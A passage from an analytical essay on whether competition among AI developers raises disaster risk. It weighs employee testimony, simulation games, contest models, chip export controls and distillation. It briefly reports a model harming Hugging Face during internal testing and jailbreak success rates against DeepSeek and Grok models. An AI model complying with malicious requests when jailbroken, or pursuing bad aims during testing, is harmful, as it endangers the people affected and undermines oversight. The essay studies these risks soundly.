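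Both accounts could be true. The Verge's source said GPT-5.2 was ready, and a company can release a finished model a week or two early without skipping any tests. Anyone who cites the Code Red as evidence of lower safety would need to show which precautions OpenAI dropped.

Testing time before release is also an imperfect measure of care. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. A developer could double its testing time before release and still be careless at the stage where the danger is greatest.

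### What employees report

Staff are valuable witnesses because they can see what their employer skips. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches before he resigned. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

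*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees thought the newest internal models were too powerful to release safely, and that some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits first.

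These accounts are better evidence of haste than of its cause. A company can hurry because a rival is close, because its investors want revenue or because its leaders believe in fast development. Robinson reportedly criticized OpenAI's culture, which might persist even if every rival disappeared. People who resign or speak to reporters are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

Mills also reports evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The two companies were competing closely at the time, so competition evidently doesn't always stop companies from taking precautions that could slow them down.

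Complaints about haste at OpenAI predate the current contest. In 2024 an anonymous employee said that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the product was safe, according to TechYes, citing The Washington Post. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI (making AI systems act as people intend), had resigned that May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he thought safety culture had lost out over the previous years.

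The timing of Leike's complaint fits poorly with the claim that a long lead makes a developer more careful. The period he described includes most of the long stretch when GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index. OpenAI may have felt threatened anyway, but its public lead doesn't seem to have given its safety staff as much room as Armstrong's model would predict.

### What players do in a simulated race

Researchers use role-play to study competition between AI developers because they can't rerun the history of AI with fewer companies. In one exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, who decided each turn what research to pursue,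 what to keep secret and whom to work with.

In games where all research was public, a race between the companies almost always developed. Players running companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in their own research. Those close to building the most powerful AI either left safety to the end or tried to get governments to share the expense. In quite a few games, the runner-up launched an attack to stop the leader.

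Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. In some games the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In the games that went best, players recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and used strict verification. This roughly matches Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can sustain a slower pace only if they find out soon enough when one of them secretly speeds up.

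In these games, more than one team often built the most powerful kind of AI on the final turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe. A single failure was enough to cause a bad ending, so every developer that built such a system added to the danger, not only the first.

The games are weak evidence about real companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the exercise to resemble a race, and companies in it pull ahead unless governments act early. They ran no games without rivals for comparison. Three facilitators who co-wrote the paper drew the lessons from memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games.

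The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and many players already worried about AI risk. It is a little alarming that even these players neglected safety, but they were playing roles and may have done what they thought a ruthless chief executive would do.

Ordinary experiments can separate the effect of competition from the effect of the script, because the experimenter decides who faces a rival. Bennett and colleagues note that several laboratory studies have linked competition to unethical behaviour. For AI races, a useful experiment would give some teams a close rival and others a distant one or none, then compare how much each group spent on safety. The teams would still not have careers and billions of dollars at stake, as real developers do.

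### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. In his second essay on pacing the frontier, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to keep up. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

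This is plausible because many recruits, unlike ordinary customers, understand the technology and can ask detailed questions about how a company works, so they may reward precautions that the public never sees. Skilled researchers are also scarce enough for companies to care what they think. But Amodei doesn't say how many practices spread this way, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

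His best recent example is embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the attack on Hugging Face had also given governments and other companies a strong reason to want outside scrutiny, and the two influences are hard to separate.

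Companies can also retreat from a shared practice, as four of the large developers did when they weakened or dropped their promises to pause. A written promise may be easy to copy because it requires little of a company until the company has to keep it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect is real and usually good. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he worries that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because Anthropic likes it, and that the company that lost the candidate may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

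His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which encourages competitors to race on capability as well as safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for such systems. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

He also concedes that a company can set an example without leading, though with less force, and Mowshowitz uses this against him. Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose that Anthropic's example as leader cuts every developer's risk by 10 per cent, while the faster race raises it by 10 per cent. R then falls only from 0.26 to 0.26 × 0.90 × 1.10 = 0.257. Suppose instead that from second place the example cuts risk by 7 per cent and the faster race raises it by only 3 per cent. R then falls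 to 0.26 × 0.93 × 1.03 = 0.249, so second place is better.

With other numbers, leading would be better. Evidence that rivals copied a practice therefore doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. People will tend to agree with Amodei if they think the copied practices are nearly enough to prevent a disaster, and with Mowshowitz if they think those practices are far from enough.

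### How large the effect could be

The link between competitive pressure and haste is much better documented than how much that pressure affects safety at AI developers. Biologists finish projects sooner but do them less well when rivals are working on the same ones, emissions inspectors pass more high-polluting cars when they have competitors, and people inside OpenAI have described rushed tests. None of this evidence measures how much the chance of disaster would fall if a developer had more time.

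Estimates of the effect differ widely even within car inspection. In New York, an extra competitor led inspectors to pass about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed, while in Chile it halved the number of polluting cars they rejected. To see how much this uncertainty could matter, suppose that easing competitive pressure cut both rL and rF by 1 per cent. R would then fall from 0.26 to 0.257 in the example with the worse leader. If it halved both, R would fall to 0.13.

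Changing who arrives first could not change R as much, because with rL at 0.30 and rF at 0.20, R stays between 0.20 and 0.30 for any p. The incentive effect could therefore be trivial, or could outweigh anything a government might achieve by favouring the safer developer. An argument for or against a restraint should be tested with both a small and a large incentive effect, especially if it relies on the leader using extra time well.

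Developers' own records could narrow the range. For each model, they would need to show how long the tests lasted, which tests staff cut short, what problems turned up later, and how close the company believed its nearest rival to be. Comparing periods when a developer's rivals were close with periods when it had a comfortable lead would help separate the effects of competitive pressure from those of company culture. Embedded evaluators could collect these records at several companies, if their contracts allowed it.

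## Working out the effect of slowing the leader's rivals

A restraint on rivals makes the leader more likely to arrive first, and it may also change how careful everyone is. To separate the two effects, suppose they happen one after the other. The odds shift first, while every developer takes the same care as before. The leader's chance of arriving first rises by Δp and the rivals' chance falls by the same amount, so the risk changes by Δp times the difference between the leader's danger and theirs. Care changes second, with the new odds fixed. A change in the leader's danger then counts in proportion to its new chance of arriving first, p′, and a change in the rivals' danger in proportion to theirs, 1 − p′. Adding the two steps gives:

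**ΔR = Δp × (rL − rF) + p′ × ΔrL + (1 − p′) × ΔrF**

The first term is the selection effect, and the other two make up the incentive effect. Suppose a restraint raises p from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Case | rL after | rF after | Selection | Incentive | R before | R after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worse leader, nobody changes their care | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.020 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Worse leader becomes more careful | 0.275 | 0.20 | +0.020 | −0.020 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
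| Worse leader becomes more careful, rivals cut corners | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.020 | −0.014 | 0.26 | 0.266 |
| Better leader, nobody changes their care | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.020 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Better leader becomes complacent | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.020 | +0.024 | 0.24 | 0.244 |

If the leader is the worse developer and the rivals stay as careful as they were, the restraint lowers the risk only if the eased pressure brings rL below 0.275. That would cut the leader's danger by only one twelfth, but nobody knows whether a longer lead would produce even that. If the rivals respond by cutting corners and rF rises to 0.25, rL has to fall below 0.2625. If the leader is the better developer, the restraint lowers the risk without any change in care, but complacency that raises rL from 0.20 to 0.225 would cancel the benefit.

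Slowing the rivals also makes the leader's care matter more. A change in the leader's danger counts one and a half times as much as the same change in the rivals' danger when p is 0.6, and four times as much when p is 0.8. A government that slows the rivals therefore has more reason to watch the leader.

The order of the two steps changes how the total splits between the incentive and selection effects, but not the total itself. In the third row, if care had changed before the odds, the incentive effect would have been +0.002 and the selection effect +0.004, which still add up to 0.006. Saying that eased pressure "saved 0.014" in this case would be a mistake without explaining how we divided the total.

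### Whether a leader relaxes

Economists have written extensively about contests, in which people spend effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, describe the usual account of contests between unequal players. The weaker player cuts back because it is unlikely to win and extra effort gains it little, and the stronger player can then ease off too. The survey by Chowdhury, Esteve-Gonzalez and Mukherjee (2023), *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, notes that unequal abilities often lead to low effort, and that some policies level the playing field partly to prevent this.

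The all-pay auction is a simple model of the idea. Everyone pays their bid, and the highest bidder gets the prize. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, write out how two bidders behave when the prize is worth x1 to the stronger one and a smaller amount, x2, to the weaker one:

- The stronger bidder bids x2/2 on average.
- The weaker bidder often bids nothing, and bids x2²/(2 × x1) on average.
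- It follows that the weaker bidder wins with probability x2/(2 × x1).

The bids represent effort spent on speed. If the prize is worth 10 to the leader and 8 to the follower, the leader wins 60 per cent of the time. Its average effort is 4 and the follower's is 3.2. If a chip ban doubles what the follower must spend per unit of progress, the effect is the same as halving the prize's value to the follower, from 8 to 4. The leader then wins 80 per cent of the time, its average effort falls to 2, and the follower's falls to 0.8. The rise in p is the same as in the running example, but here it comes with a halving of the leader's effort, because the leader never needs to bid more than the follower's highest worthwhile bid.

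This is encouraging for anyone who wants to slow the rivals, since a leader in less of a hurry has more time for precautions. But *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) uses the same model to show that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. If we add to the example a third contestant, who values the prize at 3.5, that contestant stays out while the leader takes part, and total effort is 2.8. Without the leader, the other two are closely matched and their total effort is about 3.3. In this example, a government that removed the leader to slow AI development would speed it up instead.

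Gale and Stegeman showed that the exclusion result depends on the rule that the highest bidder always wins. If the strongest bidder has to win by a set margin, it adds the margin to its bid and the odds stay the same, so the politician collects more by keeping it in. This matters for AI because a leader may want to be far ahead rather than just ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If the leader in the example needed a margin of 3 to get what it wanted, its average effort after the chip ban would be 5, more than the 4 it spent before the ban. The comparison is loose, because if the leader misses the margin, the prize goes to a weaker bidder in the auction but might go to nobody in AI.

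Drugov and Ryvkin doubt that the usual account is well founded. They compared widely used models in which both players choose their effort once, and found essentially only one that fits the account exactly. In another, the advantage makes the stronger player's effort more effective, so that player works harder and total effort rises, even though the weaker player does less. In a third group, the effect of inequality depends on whether it comes from strengthening one player, weakening the other or both. Chip controls weaken the follower, which in many of these models lowers total effort because it reduces the players' combined ability.

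Empirical studies don't settle the question either. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which the presence of a star made other competitors do worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming. March and Sahm (2016) also describe the evidence as mixed in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*. It is reasonable to expect a follower that falls far behind to become discouraged more often than one that stays close, but I have little confidence in any forecast of what a leading AI company will do next.

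### Safety or more speed

A leader that puts less effort into speed may not put more into safety. It could instead raise prices or build more products. Some safety work can continue without slowing development, but delaying a model to fix a problem uses up part of the lead.

Anthropic's paper explains why a leading developer wants a longer lead. It argues that if Chinese developers were level or close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. This agrees with evidence from other fields that people rush when they expect close competition. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, though, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". Democracies use the time to set rules and norms, strengthen their defences against hacking and spread American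 AI through the world economy. If the lead is still growing, the developers can't have used much of it for delays.

Anthropic wants some of the extra time to go to safety, and it thinks a large lead would help the United States influence Chinese practice. But its scenario is closer to using a lead to extend it than to pausing. A restraint on China also does not slow the American companies that are only weeks behind the leader.

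Someone asked to support a restraint on rivals could therefore ask the leader to say in advance which tests it would add, how long they would take, and how small it would let its lead become before it stopped running them. If the leader can't answer, the judge should leave ΔrL at zero, though the selection effect alone could still justify the restraint if the leader is the better developer.

### Why China's developers might be worse

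The main real-world attempt to slow rivals is the American effort to keep advanced chips and models from Chinese developers. Its supporters often describe AI as a race between countries. For example, Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first, and in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

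Anthropic's argument is mostly about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and AI could do that work instead. The company points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also says that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. If a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together on its own, the party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

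The argument also concerns safety practice. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Many capable Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards.

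Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from any measure that slowed them. The facts about surveillance can be established without relying on Anthropic, and the 94 per cent figure came from a government body, although that body isn't neutral either. The evidence on safety practice supports a narrower conclusion than the one Anthropic draws. Two Chinese developers scored above xAI on the Future of Life Institute's index, and a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58. If weak safeguards alone justified cutting off a developer's chips, they would justify doing so to at least one American company too.

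The argument about intentions is therefore more distinctive. It is a judgement about a government more than its companies, and it matters most to people who mainly fear a lasting dictatorship.

### When the restraint hits only some rivals

So far the formula has treated all the rivals as one group, but chip controls slow only the Chinese ones. The effect then depends on who gains whatever chance the Chinese rivals lose.

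Suppose that the leader has a 60 per cent chance of arriving first, other American developers 30 per cent and Chinese developers 10 per cent. Let their chances of causing a disaster be 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35. The average over the rivals is still 0.20 and R is still 0.26, so this is the same worse leader as before. Now suppose that chip controls halve the Chinese developers' chance, and that the others share the gain in proportion to the chances they already had:

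| | Risk if first | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leader | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.633 |
| Other American developers | 0.15 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| Chinese developers | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| **R** | | **0.260** | **0.255** |

The risk falls, even though the leader is worse than its average rival, because the developers who lose ground are worse than the ones who gain it. The Chinese developers' risk is 0.35, compared with an average of 0.25 for everyone else, so moving five percentage points of probability from them to the others lowers the overall risk by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. If the leader gained all five points, the reduction would be half as large.

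In the two-group formula, most of this improvement would appear as a fall in rF, which looks like an incentive effect even though nobody became more careful. If a measure targets only some of the rivals, it is safer to split them up before using the formula.

In the example, controls could lower the risk by at most 0.01 through selection, even if they stopped the Chinese developers completely, because those developers had only a 10 per cent chance of winning to begin with. Someone who gives them a 40 per cent chance, or thinks a Chinese victory would almost certainly be a disaster, would get a much larger figure. Both the chance of a Chinese victory and the chance that it would lead to disaster are open to dispute, so an advocate of controls should state them separately.

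### How far the controls have slowed China

Chips are the natural target because they are physical. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) notes that algorithms and know-how spread easily, whereas chips come from a narrow, specialised supply chain that governments can police. The United States restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment as early as 2019 and of AI chips in 2022, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years.

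The resulting gap in hardware is large. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that the best American-designed chips were around four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung puts the American stock of advanced AI chips at roughly ten times China's.

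People in the Chinese industry say the chip shortage hurts. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". These statements deserve some weight because Chinese companies have little reason to advertise a weakness to their investors, though any that hope Washington will relax the rules do have a reason to complain.

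It is much harder to tell how many months the controls have cost. The best figures on the Chinese lag begin in 2023, after the main chip controls had started, so there is no earlier period to compare. A rough calculation is still possible. According to CNAS, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. If a developer loses part of its computing power and everything else stays the same, it has to wait for the requirement to fall by the same proportion:

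**Extra delay in months = 8 × log₂(1 ÷ share of computing power left)**

With a tenth of the computing power, the delay would be about 27 months, but Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The comparison is crude, because a country with fewer chips can concentrate them on a few large training runs, and the eight-month figure comes from older models. But it suggests that Chinese developers have found ways around most of the disadvantage that the chip counts imply.

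### Smuggling, rented chips and copied answers

Rivals can get restricted chips despite the controls. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to China. Chung says that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, once supplied Huawei with millions of advanced chips because of a basic compliance failure. He thinks evaders have the advantage because they set up new front companies faster than officials can blacklist the old ones.

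Chinese companies can also rent access to chips they can't buy. Export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and according to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* includes an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, but they can't show whether those chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

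Distillation needs fewer chips. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and it quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data supply. CNAS notes that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 little more than four months after o1 came out, and that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how. DeepSeek's own efficient methods also contributed to R1, so the short gap can't be attributed to copying alone.

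A developer can fight distillation without waiting for a government. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, from using its services, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone so far. Companies can get around such a ban with fraudulent accounts that hide their ownership. Limiting access also doesn't stop a developer from training its own model from scratch. Chip controls and access limits may strengthen each other, though, because a distiller still needs computing power to train on the answers it collects.

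Both measures can harm safety. If a developer protects its lead by publishing less, its rivals may also learn less about how to make their models safe. Chinese companies that are short of chips might cut testing before they cut training. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, but either would raise rF in the running example.

The delay formula gives a rough idea of how tight the controls would have to be to produce the lead that Anthropic wants. Starting from a lag of seven months, and assuming that American developers keep their pace:

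| Cut in Chinese developers' computing power | Extra delay | Resulting lag |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 3 months | 10 months |
| 35% | 5 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 15 months |
| 77% | 17 months | 24 months |

If remote access supplies a quarter of China's computing power, ending it completely would leave the lag under 12 months. The effect could be larger if companies reserve their rented chips for their most advanced models, as the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance suggest. Also stopping distillation would lengthen the lag further, but we can't use the formula to estimate by how much. A two-year lead seems unachievable without far better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

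### Policy at the end of November 2026

American policy loosened before it tightened. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, outside laboratories had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff.

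Officials disagreed about how strict to be. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. Singh reports that the rule also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get a licence for advanced chips. Tencent's president said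 the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. The next day Nvidia disclosed, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping even its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter.

China's government has also been restraining its own developers. According to Financial Express, about 600,000 H200 chips were held in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to use Chinese processors, had not let them into the mainland. This makes the effect of American policy on p harder to estimate, since relaxing the controls might put fewer chips in Chinese data centres than Washington allowed. Beijing's policy also weakens the claim that selling American chips would keep China dependent on them. CNAS warns that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control, while Anthropic sees little sign of one that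 could compete.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the dispute over chips was unresolved and that the two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, and that China could again restrict the rare earths that American industry needs. Chung complains that Washington has already traded away controls once, by suspending a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in return for a pause in China's restrictions on rare earths.

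That instability weakens the case for relying on the controls. They can change who arrives first only if they last until somebody is close to arriving. If Washington might bargain a control away in January, Chinese companies have a reason to stockpile chips, and American developers can't count on a lead when they plan.

### The case against racing

Opponents of a race with China don't have to oppose chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the wish to be first drive one's decisions about AI. They say this usually implies two priorities, avoiding anything that slows your own developers and slowing your competitors. A country could adopt only the second by denying chips to China while still making its own companies pass strict tests. Arguments against racing therefore apply most strongly to people who cite China as a reason not to regulate the leader.

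Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma that they think describes their opponents' view. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They then argue that racing is more dangerous than this assumes, and lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. That change alone doesn't make restraint the better choice for either country. Racing still gets a country 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races.

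The argument also relies on their claim that a country can influence whether its opponent races. Suppose the opponent races with probability a if you race and b if you hold back. With the revised payoffs, racing is worth 4 − 3a on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so holding back is better when a − b is more than one third. Holding back would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a Chinese race from 90 to 50 per cent, but not if it lowered the chance only to 70 per cent. They meant their numbers only as a ranking, so the one-third threshold shouldn't be taken literally, but the calculation does show that the main disagreement is about how much China's plans depend on America's.

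AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen, within days of the new chip rule, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is limited evidence that a restraint on rivals doesn't rule out every agreement. But the account came from the American treasury secretary, and a promise about military decisions is much easier to make than one to develop AI more slowly.

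Racing can also undermine the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Much of that research consists of testing whether models are dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models, and to use it in their work, before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs better models more than anything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that several of the dangers require a treaty or a law, which better models won't provide.

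They also doubt that the winner would gain lasting control. People who argue for racing assume that powerful AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough for that, and the winner might have to be many generations ahead. Such a lead would be hard to keep. Theft of the leading model would close much of the gap, if the thief had enough chips to run and improve it. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the most capable state spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI that speeds up AI research could still open a large gap.

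If winning doesn't bring control, slowing rivals only delays their arrival, but the delay might still help. With two independent arrivals, at risks of 0.30 and 0.20, the total risk was 0.44 whoever came first. If preparation during the extra months cuts the rival's risk from 0.20 to 0.10, the total falls to 1 − (0.70 × 0.90) = 0.37. This is a better argument for chip controls than the hope of a permanent victory, but it holds only if governments and companies use the delay to prepare.

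A restraint that works too well can be dangerous, because a country that expects its opponent to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to prevent it, by sabotaging data centres or even bombing them. Powerful AI could also make nuclear deterrence less stable. In the running example with the better leader, slowing the rivals lowers R from 0.24 to 0.22. An additional, independent 2.6 per cent chance of a disastrous war would cancel that gain. China's threats in November were about trade and minerals, far short of war, but the controls it was responding to had left its developers only months behind.

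## Working out the effect of binding only the leader

A restraint on the leader slows the frontrunner and leaves its rivals free. The leader becomes less likely to arrive first, and if the restraint includes real precautions, it also becomes less dangerous if it does. Take the worse leader of the running example, with p = 0.6, rL = 0.30, rF = 0.20 and R = 0.26. Suppose a rule cuts p to 0.4 and rL to 0.25. If the rivals stay as careful as they were, the risk becomes

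**R = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.22**

Counting the shift in odds first, as before, attributes half of the 0.04 reduction in R to selection and half to the leader's extra care. But the rivals now arrive first 60 per cent of the time, so a change in their care affects R one and a half times as much as an equal change in the leader's. If the tighter race makes them hurry, every 0.01 added to rF adds 0.006 to R. The whole gain is lost if rF rises by 0.04 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.067, to about 0.267.

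| Case | rL after | rF after | Selection | Incentive | R before | R after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worse leader, rivals as careful as before | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.020 | −0.020 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Worse leader, rivals cut corners | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.020 | +0.040 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Better leader, rivals as careful as before | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.020 | −0.020 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Better leader, rule slows it without making it safer | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.020 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

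In this case, binding a better leader does not lower risk even when the rule works as intended, because the leader's extra care only offsets the added risk from letting worse developers win the race.

Not knowing which developer is worse matters less for this restraint than for one on the rivals. Let q again be the probability that the leader is the worse developer. The selection effect averages 0.02 × (1 − 2q), and the leader's extra care lowers the risk by 0.02 in either case, so the expected change is −0.04 × q. At q = 0.5, the rule lowers the risk by 0.02 on average, whereas slowing the rivals did not lower it. An increase of only 0.033 in rF would cancel this reduction.

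### When the rivals cut corners

Armstrong's racing model gives some idea of when rF will rise. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader in that model picks a safety level of 0.4 and wins. Suppose a law requires more safety from the leader and nothing from the second team. Armstrong and colleagues don't study this case, so the figures below extend their model by assuming that the leader does the legal minimum and that the second team gives up only as much safety as it needs to win, which puts it 0.2 below the leader.

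| Safety the law requires of the leader | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| No rule | Leader | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.50 | Second team | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.60 | Second team | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.80 | Second team | 0.60 | 40% |
| 1.00 | Second team | 0.80 | 20% |

A weak rule does harm. A requirement just above 0.4 is the worst, since it lets the second team win with a safety level of little more than 0.2. The rule helps only above 0.6, which is the leader's unregulated safety level plus its lead. A strict rule works well because the second team has to give up less safety to beat a leader slowed by the rule.

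This is too hopeful if several unbound rivals are close together, because they would race each other. A second-place team only a month ahead of the third could end up cutting safety as much as the leader had to before the law.

Rivals are more likely to stay careful if they are too far behind to see a chance of overtaking the leader, or if they know the rule will apply to them as soon as they catch up. They have the most reason to cut corners when they are weeks behind and expect the restraint to be brief, because they then have little time to overtake. The American companies are closer to this second situation than to the first.

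### Whether followers catch up or slow down too

Rivals may slow when the leader does, because they get part of their progress from the leader. The figures so far leave out this effect. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways followers gain from a leader's work. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

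Followers can also learn from a release without copying anything. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the model showed that letting an AI reason longer before answering works at scale. Competitors, including DeepSeek, then knew where to put their effort. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States goes, the sooner China will have comparable systems.

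Some technological leads do last. The makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chipmaking machines have kept theirs for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. Computing power gives AI leaders some of the same protection. Leaders can also learn from their rivals. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer its techniques.

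If an AI leader's progress speeds up its followers, slowing the leader should slow them too. *America First*, a newsletter essay, uses this reasoning to ask whether the United States could slow AI worldwide without a treaty. It describes its evidence that Chinese progress depends on American models as mostly "a few interesting tweets". In one of them, the researcher Gavin Leech roughly estimated how much different factors had contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The essay treats the matter as speculation and proposes measuring what share of each foreign release derives from what American models have already shown in public.

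A small model shows what that share would tell us. Suppose a follower makes some progress through its own research and copies the rest, and that it copies faster when it is further behind because there is more to copy:

**Follower's pace = own research + k × gap**

Epoch AI's figures, 14 points a year for the frontier and a gap of eight points to open-weight models, can anchor the model. If that gap is steady, the followers are also gaining 14 points a year. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and copying dries up with it. The time a follower needs to draw level then depends on how much of its pace was its own:

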